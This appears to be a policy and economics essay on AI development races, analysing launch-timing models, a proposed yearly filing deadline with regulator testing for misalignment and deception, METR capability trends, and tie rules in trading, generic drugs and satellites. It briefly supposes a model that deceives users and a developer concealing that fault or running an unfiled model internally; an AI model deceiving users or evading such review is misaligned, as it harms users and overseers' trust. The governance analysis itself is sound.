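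Choi and colleagues define this failure as a loss in the firms' combined profit, which may not match the public interest. When a catastrophe would do very large harm to society and the two periods count about equally, the model implies that society does best if no firm launches in the first period. So for the most serious risks, firms that wait to learn from each other are doing what the public would want, and no launch-timing rule is needed to correct them.

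Choi and colleagues also find that the type of failure depends on how likely danger is. When the chance of danger is low, firms can race to the bottom. When it is higher, they can wait too long, and when it is higher still, no firm would launch early in any case. With a liability of 1 and equally weighted periods, this last threshold is about 73%. A developer that thought its product this risky would hold back without a rule, as long as it expected to pay for a good part of the damage.

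### More firms, and the choice between speed and safety

Both models assume premise 4, that firms use extra time to make products safer. In Qi's model, time automatically improves quality and reduces harm. In Choi and colleagues' model, firms always test while they wait. Choi and colleagues note that they leave out decisions about how much to invest in safety.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies that decision. In the model, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of getting there first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but slows the firm down. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes into speed, and AGI is more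 dangerous when it arrives.

Once there are more than a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect reaching AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three authors work, that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but when the number of firms is below the same threshold, it can also make the outcome safer, because they can spend on both speed and safety.

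Qi also finds that more firms mean earlier launches, but this is partly because the model assumes that the first firm keeps 70% of the market however many rivals it has. The others divide the remaining 30%, so coming second is worth less with every new firm. Solving the equation for three firms gives a first launch at about 0.17, compared with 0.38 for two. But if a third firm also reduced the winner's share, say to 50% with 25% for each of the others, the first launch would come at about 0.47, later than with two firms. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' result is more informative because it concerns how firms use their resources as well as how they divide a market.

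The number of firms also affects what a single careful company can achieve. According to UChicago Harris, a firm that can convincingly commit to moving more slowly should lead its competitors to slow down too, which can leave them all better off. Qi's two-firm example gives a similar result. Suppose Company A binds itself not to launch before 2.40. Company B no longer has to fear that A will launch first, so it waits until just before 2.40 and earns about 0.50. Company A earns 0.215, the same as it would have earned in the race.

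Anthropic's case against pausing alone can still hold despite this, because Anthropic has several rivals. If the example had a third company, A's promise would not slow the other two, since they would still be racing each other. The promise also has to be one A can't go back on, which was not true of Anthropic's policy.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) are somewhat more hopeful about two firms that can see and respond to each other's progress. In their model, the risk of disaster depends on how far the most capable system has moved ahead of safety research, and a disaster ends both firms' profits. If the risk is low, racing is the only stable outcome of the kind they mainly study. At intermediate levels, racing and holding back are both stable, and at high levels only holding back is. Faster progress in safety research also favors holding back, though it alone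 never rules out racing.

Restraint is harder to sustain when a firm can hide what it has built until launch, because the firm can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. Any rule that lengthens the time between building a model and launching it may therefore make restraint harder to sustain, since a lead could stay hidden for longer unless rivals can see what is being built.

### When a better model is a more dangerous one

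The assumption that harm falls as quality rises is reasonable for many ordinary failures, because a more developed model should make fewer mistakes and follow instructions more reliably. The assumption is wrong for misuse, where a model is dangerous because it is good at something. If a model can help someone make a biological weapon, improving its knowledge and reasoning will make that help more useful unless the safeguards improve too.

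Cybersecurity is an intermediate case, since the same abilities serve attackers and defenders. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) cites two findings about Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The UK AI Security Institute found that it was the first model to complete a simulated multi-step network intrusion. Before the model's public release, Mozilla used it to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox.

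Landolt and colleagues model the contest over such flaws. A defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it. An attacker needs only a working exploit, and can sometimes get one by studying the patch. Giving both sides the same stronger model does not help the defender and can leave it worse off. The defender benefits from having the stronger model first. The size of the effect is uncertain because the strengths they assign to each side come partly from a panel of language models, but the defender does have more steps to complete.

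For risks like these, the harm column in the first table can't be right. Moving a launch from 0.38 to 2.40 would put a far more capable model on the market, and its safety would depend on what the developer and the defenders had done in the meantime. The firms ignore harm, so the launch dates in the table don't depend on the harm formula and may be right even if the model is wrong about whether the later product is safer.

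A developer may also want to go first for safety reasons, regardless of market share. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models firms that each believe their own safety methods are better than their rival's, and so think that going first lowers the chance of catastrophe for everyone. The extra value a firm sees in leading equals the loss from a catastrophe multiplied by the difference between its estimates of the two firms' chances of a safe outcome. If that loss is ten times what the winner stands to gain, and a firm puts its own chance of a safe outcome at 90% and its rival's at 80%, this motive is worth as much to it as the whole prize. Both firms can have this motive at once, and a rule that split the market evenly between them would not weaken it.

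## Common filing deadlines with a shared approval date

In Qi's model, a rule that removes only part of the first firm's advantage gains little time. A common filing deadline is meant to remove all of it. Developers that meet the deadline get approval on the same day, so none can launch before the others. *Rolling Thresholds for AGI Scaling Regulation*, a LessWrong post, outlines such a scheme for AI but leaves several important details open.

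### The yearly calendar

Each company that wants to train a cutting-edge model first registers a plan with the regulator. The plan describes how the company expects the model to behave and which unexpected problems would make the company stop training. On January 1 the regulator raises the cap on the size of training runs, and companies can start training the models they registered. The regulator could measure size by the amount of computation used or by the number of parameters (the adjustable values a model learns).

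Companies that file by June 30 are treated as filing at the same time. The regulator then has six months to test their models. It updates its tests continually and may keep some of them secret, and it could let outsiders, including rival companies, look for unsafe behavior. On December 31 it approves the models that behaved as their developers predicted and showed no sign of misalignment or deception. It handles models filed after June 30 in the order they arrive.

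For the following year, alignment researchers can use the new models to test theories and to design tests for the next generation, which companies begin training at the same time. If no model of the new size passes, the regulator postpones the next cap increase until one does. Companies can train models the size of those from two or three generations back without oversight.

The plan relies mainly on access to the US market to make companies comply. It puts few limits on what customers do with an approved model, partly to make that market more attractive. It does not require a yearly pace, and it allows a shorter review if the regulator can test models reliably in less time.

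### Finishing in January or in June

Suppose Company A finishes its model on January 31 and Company B finishes on June 30. If both pass, both can start selling on December 31, so A's five-month lead gives it no extra time on the market. A could have spent those five months on more testing without losing a customer. It also doesn't have to trust B to go slowly, because B gains nothing by going fast. The deadline is therefore more robust than a promise between the two companies, which either could break.

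A common deadline leaves some reward for speed. A company running late in June can still gain by skipping tests to meet the deadline. Companies that miss it race each other again, because the regulator reviews their filings in the order they arrive.

The shared approval date also creates a new reward for being the only company to pass. If A passes and B fails, A may have the newest generation of models to itself for months. Because this reward depends on satisfying the regulator rather than on being fastest, it encourages safety work as far as the tests can detect it. It also gives companies a reason to look for faults in each other's models. The plan is meant to make use of this, since a company that has fixed a fault in its own model knows where to look for it in a rival's. But a company could also exaggerate a rival's faults, so the regulator would have to check each claim.

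### A fault found two weeks before the deadline

Suppose a developer discovers on June 16 that its model sometimes deceives users, and that a proper fix will take four weeks. It can file on time and hope the regulator misses the fault, or fix the model and file two weeks late.

The developer loses two weeks of sales by filing late if the regulator starts reviewing late models immediately and takes the usual six months, but it loses a year if it has to wait for the next yearly deadline.

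The developer will compare that delay with the delay it faces if the regulator finds the fault. Suppose a developer that files the faulty model keeps working on the repair during the review. If the regulator finds the fault, the developer learns of the rejection on December 31 and files the repaired model that day. The last column of the table shows how likely detection must be before repairing first gives the shorter expected delay.

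| Treatment of late filings | Delay if the developer repairs first | Delay if it files on time and the regulator finds the fault | Repairing first is better if the chance of detection is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate review | 2 weeks | 26 weeks | 8% |
| A new common deadline every three months | 13 weeks | 26 weeks | 50% |
| A new common deadline once a year | 52 weeks | 52 weeks | Never |

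With one deadline a year, repairing the fault always delays launch by a year, while hiding it does so only if the regulator finds it. A developer that cared only about delay would therefore always file the faulty model. Heavy penalties for concealment, or liability for harm the fault might cause, could persuade it to repair the model instead, so a strict deadline needs to be paired with a measure like these. With immediate review, even fairly weak tests are enough to make repairing the fault the better choice.

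The plan's rule for late models could turn out lenient or harsh. Its author expects the regulator's staff to alternate between designing tests and applying them, and from July to December they would be busy with the models filed on time. If they did not start on late models until January, filing two weeks late would delay a model by about six months, as much as getting caught would. Keeping a few evaluators free in July would avoid this.

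With leniency, some companies would file late just to make their models more capable, but that seems a smaller problem than having a rule that pushes companies to hide faults.

### What developers would do with the spare months

A developer that finishes in February has four months left, and the deadline does not determine whether it spends them on safety, capability or another project.

Suppose a launch is worth 100 to the developer and its model has an 80% chance of passing, so filing now has an expected value of 80. A month of safety work would raise the chance to 90% and the expected value to 90. A month of capability work would leave the chance at 80% but raise the value of a launch to 115, for an expected value of 92, so the developer chooses capability.

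Now suppose the regulator has better tests, and the current model has only a 70% chance of passing. The month of safety work still raises that to 90%, for an expected value of 90, while the month of capability work gives only 80.5. In this example, the developer has the extra month because of the deadline, but whether it uses that month for safety work depends on the quality of the tests.

The registered predictions also favor safety work somewhat. If a developer adds new abilities at the last minute, its model may no longer match the predictions it registered in January. But the developer could get around this by making vague predictions, or by predicting a very capable model from the start. The cap doesn't prevent late improvements either, since it limits only the size of the training run. The plan leaves open how to treat improvements made after the main run, or gained by letting a model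 do more computation for each answer.

A shared launch date may also increase competition over capability. Customers would see several new models on the same day, and a developer with a slightly weaker model could not make up for it by launching earlier.

There is a little evidence on what leads developers to do more safety work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) shows that the company's recorded working time on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026, the largest absolute increase among its main research areas. Growth sped up after a July incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI made this increase without a common deadline and while competing hard with its rivals. Time may therefore not be the main constraint on safety work, although the figures can't show what OpenAI would have done if it had been unable to launch for six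 months.

### A rising cap without a common date

One reader of the plan suggested raising the cap smoothly, or in small weekly or monthly steps. Each model would have its own fixed interval for training and evaluation. The reader argued that this interval already removes the incentive to rush, so companies would not have to train and file at the same time as each other.

The plan's author replied that smaller steps could make the tests more reliable, because each new model would be more like those researchers had already studied. But the author thought companies would train quickly to launch before their models became outdated, and regretted losing the chance to compare models side by side.

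The first of these objections holds if the interval starts at filing, because a company that trains faster can file and launch sooner. If the interval starts when training begins and lasts a year, a company that starts on March 1 launches the next March 1 whether training takes one month or six. Finishing sooner then brings no advantage, but companies have a reason to start the clock early, perhaps with a plan they intend to change. A rising cap partly offsets this, since a company that starts earlier has to train a smaller model.

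The reader's version also handles the fault found in June better. The developer would need two more weeks, and if the regulator extended the interval by two weeks, the developer would launch two weeks later instead of waiting much longer for the next yearly date.

Under the reader's smooth version, the companies no longer tie, because Company A can still launch a month before Company B by starting a month earlier. If a lead that short is worth little, the smooth version looks better overall.

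### Whether last year's tests would still work

The plan assumes that tests designed around one generation of models will also accurately assess the next. Whether they will depends partly on how much models improve in a year.

The research group METR measures this with the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time. Task length is how long a skilled person takes, not how long the model takes. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that time horizons on METR's tasks, most of them in software, were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. Public models now reach up to 27 hours. At the same rate, models a year later would reach 270 hours, nearly seven weeks of full-time work.

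A yearly calendar would have been easier to defend under METR's older estimate of one doubling every seven months, or just over threefold growth a year. *METR Time Horizons*, an online post from early 2026, had already estimated tenfold growth a year and predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027. The November figure is still about tenfold.

METR's tests show how quickly a set of tasks can become too easy for new models. Most of the tasks behind its first estimates took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). In January METR (2026) released a larger set, with 31 tasks of eight hours or more instead of 14, but even this contained relatively few that the latest models could not do. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, had a time horizon of 12 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure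 AI performance*, pointed out that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks. In May, a little over three months after releasing the larger set, METR warned in a notice on *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Replacing such tests takes time. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 long tasks and used estimates for the rest. Timing one person on a 270-hour task would take most of two months.

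Even when a model passes every test of ability, a regulator can still check whether it refuses dangerous requests or lies about what it has done. It is harder to show that a model is *unable* to do something dangerous, as Anthropic found with its biology tests. The best defense of a long review is probably that the plan gives the regulator six months with the new models, so it could write new tests for them instead of relying entirely on tests designed for earlier models.

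The regulator could also set the dates every six months instead of every year. At METR's current rate, growth over six months is about threefold, similar to a full year's growth on the older trend. But the review alone takes six months in the plan, so it would have to be much shorter, and researchers would have half as long to study each generation. Even a six-month schedule would be slow by current standards. Anthropic finished training three internal models between July and October 2026, according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, an Indian Express account of a METR investigation.

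### How far to trust the tenfold figure

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data to allow for errors in the human task times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. Changing the November figure by 10% would put yearly growth at about eightfold (if longer) or thirteenfold (if shorter). The time horizons were much less certain, and one plausible error could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler could not test whether more skilled people had attempted the harder tasks, which could also affect the doubling time.

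The larger doubt is whether METR's tasks resemble ordinary work. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the tasks are too neat, and that extrapolations from METR's chart greatly overstate what AI can do on real research inside AI companies. Naam also argues that the length of task OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than those extrapolations implied.

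OpenAI published estimates of how often its agents complete research tasks on their own. From March to October 2026, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. These figures support Naam on the level of ability, since the agents still failed on more than half of the shorter tasks in October. They are less clear on growth. Fitting a curve of the kind METR uses gives a time horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, which is one doubling every five months, or about fivefold a year. This is a rough estimate from only four data points, but it suggests that ability would still jump a lot between dates on a yearly calendar.

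All of these rates reflect progress without a cap on training size. A cap would presumably slow progress, and the regulator could raise it in smaller steps if its tests were falling behind. How much this would help depends on how much of the progress comes from larger training runs.

### Training size as the measure

The plan's author chose training size because regulators can measure it. Replying to a critic on LessWrong, the author wrote that regulators could be trusted to control the use of computing power and run tests agreed in advance, but not to recognize an important new algorithm. Algorithms also lack a natural scale for setting a limit.

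The critic answered that computing thresholds were already unreliable, citing Sky-T1, a cheaply trained reasoning model. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) made a broader case against rules based on the scale of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. It argued that pretraining might be "hitting a wall" and that companies were turning to reasoning instead. Pretraining has not stalled, and OpenAI's base models improved faster in 2026 than in earlier years. But reasoning did become an important second way to improve models, and a cap on training size does not limit the computation a model uses to answer.

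METR's investigation of Anthropic gives another reason for doubt. The Indian Express reports that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration, and attributed most of it to AI's help with research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of this.

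The finding covers only the acceleration in Anthropic's progress, so larger training runs may still account for much of the underlying growth. If so, a cap would slow the company but leave the newest source of speed largely unaffected.

A cap could also make new algorithms more valuable, since companies could no longer get ahead by training larger models than their rivals. The plan presents this partly as an advantage, on the assumption that progress is safer through better understanding than through blind experiment. But it also lists sudden jumps among its problems. Another LessWrong commenter worried about an advance that let a company do existing tasks with a tenth or a hundredth of the resources. That company would have a large commercial lead and a strong temptation to use a more powerful model internally without filing it.

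Better algorithms also weaken the rule that exempts older model sizes from oversight. A new model could be much more capable than models of the same size that the regulator tested three years earlier.

Some of these problems affect any fixed measure. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) accepts that all thresholds will become obsolete and wants governments to be able to update them quickly. It still prefers thresholds based on computation, combined with other measures, to thresholds based on the developer, because computation is easier to measure and verify.

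*AI #197*, by the blogger Zvi, reports that OpenAI has suggested a different measure, perplexity, which describes how badly a base model (a model fresh from pretraining) predicts text it has not seen. Lower is better. Perplexity would reflect improvements in pretraining algorithms that training size misses, but not improvements from later training or longer reasoning. A regulator using it as a cap would need a shared test text that no company had trained on. The regulator also could not know a model's perplexity before training began, whereas a company can state the size of a planned run in advance.

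### A cap that might never rise

The commenter who worried about a sudden advance in algorithms also feared a "de-facto unlimited pause". As models approached superintelligence (abilities far beyond those of people), a regulator could always find them at least somewhat dangerous. If it approved none of them, the plan's rule would postpone the next increase in the cap.

Some people would consider an indefinite halt to AI development the right outcome, since a regulator that can't show that any new model is safe has good reason to wait. The plan's author considers it unacceptable and includes several protections against it. The regulator has to keep to its schedule and may judge only certain matters, not including a model's politics. The author also hopes that announcing the calendar in advance, and approving models in the early years, will lead people to expect further approvals.

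The strongest protection is supposed to be that older model sizes are released from oversight. Because this happens after two generations, the author argues, the worst a company can suffer is a delay. That is true for a company whose model fails while a rival's passes, because the cap keeps rising and the rejected model's size is eventually two generations old.

It does not work if every model fails. The cap then stays the same and no new generation begins, so the rejected size never becomes two generations old. Counting in years instead of generations would fix this, but companies could then train models at a size where no model had ever passed the regulator's tests.

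## Rules that treat early entrants as tied in trading, medicines, satellites and science

A common deadline for AI is only a proposal, but other fields already have similar rules, which treat people who arrive close together as tied. US regulators use such rules for generic medicines and satellites, some scientific journals offer a version to authors, and economists have proposed one for stock exchanges. Nobody wrote these rules mainly to make a product safer, so they are better evidence on whether a tie removes the reward for speed than on how people use the time they gain.

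### Stock trading in batches

Most stock exchanges process orders one at a time as they arrive, so a trader whose order arrives a microsecond (a millionth of a second) before another's is first in line. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, attributed the resulting competition for speed to flawed market design. They proposed frequent batch auctions, in which the exchange collects orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then matches them at a single price.

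Suppose a dealer is offering 1,000 shares at $100.01 when news makes them worth $100.05. Traders A and B rush to buy at the old price, while the dealer rushes to cancel the offer. A's order arrives one microsecond before B's order and the dealer's cancellation. In continuous trading, A buys all the shares and makes $40 at the dealer's expense, while B gets nothing.

In a batch auction, all three messages would almost always arrive in the same interval, so the dealer's cancellation would count. Even if the dealer failed to cancel, A and B would have to bid against each other, pushing the price to about $100.05 and leaving almost no profit for either. The slides *A Market Design Perspective HFT Debate* describe this as replacing competition on speed with competition on price.

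A's one-microsecond lead would matter only if the interval ended during that microsecond. The interval lasts a tenth of a second, or 100,000 microseconds, so this would happen about once in 100,000 times. On average, A's lead would be worth at most $0.0004 instead of $40, so A would have little reason to pay for a faster connection.

In *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022) measured how common these races are. They used exchange records that include failed orders and cancellations, so they could see the losers as well as the winners. For shares in the FTSE 100, an index of large companies listed in London, they found about one race per minute per stock. Races most often lasted 5 to 10 microseconds and made up about 20% of trading volume.

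The average race was worth only about half a tick (a tick is the smallest amount by which a price can change). But there were so many races that Aquilina and colleagues estimated that around $5 billion a year was at stake in stock markets worldwide. Six firms accounted for more than 80% of all wins and losses. A modest prize was enough to keep firms racing, as it was for Hill and Stein's biologists.

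Dealers who expect to lose such races charge everyone more to trade, including ordinary investors. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that a market design that ended the races would reduce by 17% the cost of liquidity, which is roughly what investors pay to trade immediately.

That 17% is a prediction from data on continuous trading, not a result from an exchange that switched to batches. One large exchange, the Taiwan Stock Exchange, switched from matching orders in batches every few seconds to continuous trading in March 2020. An exchange that ended the race would lose some of the income it earns from selling fast data feeds and space for traders' computers close to its own, so a regulator may have to require the change.

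Batching suits trading better than AI for two reasons. First, the delay barely harms investors, even at the full-second interval that Budish and colleagues suggested in their 2013 draft. A yearly AI deadline could keep a useful, finished model from customers for months. Second, a share is the same whoever buys it first, so the race affects only who gets the profit and how much firms spend on speed. By contrast, an AI developer that stops racing might make a better product or a more dangerous one.

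### A shared first day for generic medicines

In the United States, a company that wants to sell a generic copy of a drug before the drug's patents expire can file an application stating that a patent is invalid or that the copy does not infringe it. A 1984 law rewards the first company to do so. Once its exclusivity begins, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can't approve later challengers for 180 days. Generic prices fall as more manufacturers enter the market, so six months as the only generic seller can be very profitable.

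For years few companies raced to file, because the FDA gave exclusivity only to a company that both filed first and won the patent lawsuit. Only three applicants qualified between 1984 and 1998, according to the FDA's *180-Day Exclusivity When Multiple ANDAs Are Submitted on the Same Day* (2003). After court rulings in 1998, a company no longer had to win a lawsuit to qualify, and by July 2003 more than 60 applications had received exclusivity.

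Companies then began lining up outside an FDA building to file first. Some camped next to it for anywhere from a day to more than three weeks, until the property owners banned lining up before the filing date.

In July 2003 the FDA announced that it would treat everyone who filed on the first day as a first applicant. It preferred this to a lottery or a time stamp, partly because it would no longer have to settle disputes over video evidence of who arrived first. The agency saw no public health reason to reward a company for filing minutes or seconds before another. Congress wrote shared exclusivity into law that December in a Medicare act. According to *The Law of 180-Day Exclusivity* (2016), the act substantially amended the 1984 scheme.

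The change removed the reason to camp outside, since a company that files at 4 p.m. now has the same status as one that files at 9 a.m. the same day. Filing on the first day still matters, because a company that files the next day can be shut out for the whole 180 days.

Whether this makes companies file hastily depends partly on how much warning they have. Many new drugs are protected from generic applications for five years, though companies challenging a patent can file after four. Companies know that date years in advance, so a careful one can be ready early. They have less warning when the patent office issues a new patent on a drug they have already applied to copy. The brand's owner has 30 days to report the patent to the FDA, and generic companies often file their challenges exactly 30 days after the patent appears. But by then they have already submitted the application for the drug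 itself and are only adding a legal claim.

The law also discourages companies from filing unfinished work to hold a place. An application must be substantially complete to count as first. Since 2003, a first applicant has generally forfeited its exclusivity if it failed to get at least tentative approval within 30 months.

The rule ties companies at filing but not at launch. The FDA approves each first applicant when its application is ready, and the 180 days normally start for all of them when the first one begins selling. Suppose Company A starts selling on the first day and the FDA approves Company B 60 days later. A has the generic market to itself for 60 days, and the two share it for the remaining 120. So a company can still gain by getting through review quickly. The proposed calendar for AI would remove this reward too, because all successful models would be approved on the same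 day.

The FDA had reason to keep the window short, because exclusivity is meant to encourage companies to challenge weak patents, and it is worth less to each company when more of them share it. The agency acknowledged that its approach could deprive a company of the chance to be the only generic competitor. If the window lasted a year, more companies would share the reward, and fewer might challenge patents.

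Generic companies copy an existing drug and must meet the FDA's standards whenever they file, so this case provides little evidence about whether a tie leads to safer products. The 1998 change is more relevant to AI. Companies began camping outside the FDA only after they no longer had to win in court to get the reward and just had to file first. An AI rule that gave the first filer priority in review, or any other lasting benefit, could have the same effect.

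### Filing rounds for satellites

The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) decides which companies can use which radio frequencies for satellite services. For most satellites in geostationary orbit, which stay above one point on the equator, it considers applications in the order they arrive and grants the first if the applicant is qualified, according to a 2003 FCC summary. It considers applications for constellations of satellites in other orbits in groups called processing rounds, because it worried that licensing one system would keep everyone else out of the same frequencies.

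In the application rounds described in the FCC's *Revising Spectrum Sharing Rules for Non-Geostationary Orbit, Fixed-Satellite Service Systems* (2023), the first company to apply for a set of frequencies triggered a public notice with a cut-off date. The FCC considered together all applications received by that date, gave equal rights to every company that qualified, and required those companies to negotiate in good faith about sharing. If the operators of three systems could not agree and their systems interfered with each other beyond a set limit, each could use only a third of the disputed frequencies until the interference stopped.

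Speed still brings some reward within a round, because the first company to put a working satellite into orbit chooses its third of the spectrum before the others. The tie does not extend to later rounds. A company in a later round has to reach an agreement with earlier systems or show that it will barely affect them. The FCC now limits the effect to a 3% loss of data throughput and a 0.4% change in availability. This protection ends ten years after the first approval in the later round, when the two rounds become equal. According to RCR Wireless' *FCC revamps satellite spectrum-sharing rules*, Jessica Rosenworcel, who chaired the FCC in 2023, said that systems in an earlier round get a first-mover advantage. She thought this could be good because it gives early entrants the certainty they need to invest.

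The rounds may have encouraged hasty filing. Dunstan (2026), in *When the Assembly Line Breaks Down*, argues that any company considering a satellite system has reason to apply when a round opens, even if it isn't ready to build. Four rounds between 2016 and 2021 drew 43 applications. The 2020 round brought proposals for more than 80,000 satellites, most from SpaceX and OneWeb, according to Communications Daily's *NGSO Processing Round Shows Big Plans From SpaceX, OneWeb* (2020).

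Companies were proposing huge systems long before this. Dunstan gives the example of Teledesic, which first planned 840 satellites, cut the number to 288 and gave up its license in 2003 after launching a single test satellite. But the timing of the rounds gave companies another reason to file early. In recent rounds the FCC had given rivals 90 days to apply, and a company that missed the deadline could wait years for the next round. The FCC opened the second round for the Ku and Ka bands, two important sets of frequencies, in March 2020. It opened the third more than six years later, in June 2026, according to its *Space Bureau Opens Processing Rounds* (2026), and this time gave rivals only 31 days.

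A company with a half-finished plan faces much the same choice as the AI developer that finds a fault two weeks before a yearly deadline. It may lose years if it waits to finish the plan, whereas filing now risks some money and may let it sort out the details later.

Under the rules Dunstan describes, a satellite company risked little money by taking a license. It had to guarantee $1 million when it received the license, and the guarantee rose steadily to $5 million over six years. If it gave the license up after one year, it would owe about $1.7 million, a small amount for a company planning thousands of satellites.

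The long gaps between rounds also led the FCC to begin letting companies operate outside them. In January and February 2026 it approved 7,500 more satellites for SpaceX, 4,178 for Logos and 4,504 for Amazon. For frequencies that normally required a round, it made permission conditional on joining a future one. The new rounds, opened in June, included these systems along with those of any company that filed by the July deadline. The three companies therefore got permission to start early and still counted as tied with those that waited. An AI regulator whose calendar is too slow for the industry could face the same pressure to make exceptions, probably starting with the largest companies.

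### Longer windows and larger deposits

In July 2026 the FCC changed the system of rounds but kept its rules for sharing frequencies. From 2027, rounds for the main frequencies will open every January 1 and close on October 31. The FCC concluded that under its earlier procedures, companies were still filing because they thought access was about to run out. It expects a long, predictable window to let them apply when they are ready.

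Companies can now choose whether to join a round, but priority over later systems comes with stricter conditions. According to Greenberg Traurig's *FCC Space Modernization Series (Part 3)* (2026), companies seeking that priority must post a $10 million bond within 30 days of approval. The bond shrinks as they launch satellites and reaches zero once 90% of the planned system is launched. They must also launch half of the system within six years and the rest within nine. These conditions make filing early with a vague plan much more expensive than before.

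SpaceX told the FCC that the long windows would invite a "barrage of speculative applications". It worried that a company upgrading a real system would have to prove the upgrade would not interfere with systems that existed only on paper. The FCC admitted that a longer yearly window could attract more unrealistic plans, but it expects bonds, annual fees and stricter checks for completeness to make such plans too costly. The first yearly round has not opened yet, so there is no evidence on who is right.

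The FCC considered assigning satellite companies to rounds by the date of approval instead of the date of filing. Companies objected that rivals could then file complaints to delay their approval and push them into a later round. The FCC agreed that the risk was too high and kept the filing date. The proposed AI calendar could let rivals search each other's models for faults, so it would need similar protection against complaints made only to cause delay.

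Companies also disagree about what should happen to a competitor that files on time but builds slowly. Amazon had to launch half of its planned 3,232 satellites by July 30, 2026, but by early June it had launched only 331. SpaceX wanted Amazon to permanently lose its priority for satellites launched after the deadline. The FCC waived the deadline and suspended that priority only until Amazon reaches the halfway mark or a cutoff 15 to 20 months after the deadline (Broadband Breakfast, *FCC Grants Amazon Leo Deadline Waiver*, 2026). Amazon still has to launch the whole system by July 2029.

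Some frequencies can't be shared, so regulators can't treat entrants as tied. In April 2026 the FCC refused to let SpaceX and others into several bands that existing operators already used. It had decided that one of these bands could support only one operator in the United States, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Denies Satellite Firms' Requests for Spectrum Access* (2026). AI models don't interfere with each other as satellite signals can, but a regulator may have too few testers to review many models at once.

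The satellite rules differ from the AI proposals most in their purpose. The FCC wants companies to share frequencies and then launch quickly, so it sets launch deadlines and gives the first company in orbit the first choice of frequencies when systems in the same round have to split them. The FCC did not intend equal rights to frequencies to remove the advantage of serving customers first, and they did not remove it. SpaceX was still the only company operating a low-orbit broadband constellation in the United States in June 2026.

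### Six months for the second paper

Scientists who have nearly finished a project can lose much of its value when another team publishes the same result. In 2018 the journal *PLOS Biology* announced that it would consider a second team's paper if it was submitted within six months of the first team's publication. Its editors argued that a second, independent study makes a finding more trustworthy. *The EMBO Journal* protects papers that are already under review when a rival team publishes.

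Without protection, a team that needs until June to finish its checks might skip some if it learns that a rival will publish in March. Under *PLOS Biology*'s policy, it has until September to submit. The policy gives time to the team most tempted to cut corners without making the first team wait.

The policy protects the second team from only part of what it could lose. *PLOS Biology* can publish the second team's paper, but it can't make other journals do so or make scientists cite both papers equally. The roughly 20% loss in citations that Hill and Stein found could remain even if every journal adopted the policy. Hill and Stein measured the effect of being second in general, so their results don't show whether such policies make scientists more careful. The policy could also have little effect on scientists who don't know about it or who overestimate how much being second would hurt them.

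To copy this approach, an AI regulator would have to hold back the first model until the second was ready or the window closed. If the second developer launched later, customers who had already built software around the first model may have no use for another that does the same job. Scientific papers are different because readers can use two papers on the same protein, and the second makes the first more useful.

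### How long a window AI would need

In all four cases, treating entrants as tied helps only if the window is longer than the usual lead. The FDA's one-day window is long enough for companies that would otherwise arrive minutes apart, and a trading window of a tenth of a second is at least 10,000 times as long as the most common trading race. Leads between AI developers are much longer. The best open-weight models trail the best public closed ones by about three months on some measures, and the leading closed developers are probably closer to each other than that. In November 2025, four of those closed developers launched models within about two weeks.

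The example of the two traders offers a simple way to compare windows for AI. Suppose two developers finish on dates unrelated to the deadlines, and a developer that misses one deadline must wait for the next. The chance that a deadline falls between their finish dates is the first developer's lead divided by the time between deadlines, up to 100%. The table treats two weeks as half a month.

| Time between deadlines | Chance of separating developers two weeks apart | Chance of separating developers three months apart |
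|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 50% | 100% |
| 3 months | 17% | 100% |
| 6 months | 8% | 50% |
| 12 months | 4% | 25% |

A monthly deadline would barely affect a three-month lead, while a yearly one would produce a tie three times out of four. The rest of the time, though, the slower developer would launch a full year later. A 25% chance of a 12-month gap averages out to three months, the same as without the rule. A deadline every six months gives the same average, because it leaves a 50% chance of a six-month gap.

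The value of a common deadline depends on what developers gain from being first. In trading, the faster trader takes the whole profit whether the lead is one microsecond or ten, which is why processing orders in batches works so well. If AI customers also stay with whichever model arrives first, however short its lead, a yearly deadline would remove three-quarters of the average reward for a three-month lead. The deadline would not reduce the average reward if that reward grows in proportion to the lead.

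Developers would also know the dates in advance, which helps those that expect to finish early, because a developer that will be ready in February gains nothing by being ready in January. One that expects to finish around the deadline has more reason to rush than it would without the rule, because missing the deadline by a few days could delay it by a year. Reviewing late models promptly, as might happen under the AI proposal, would shorten that delay.

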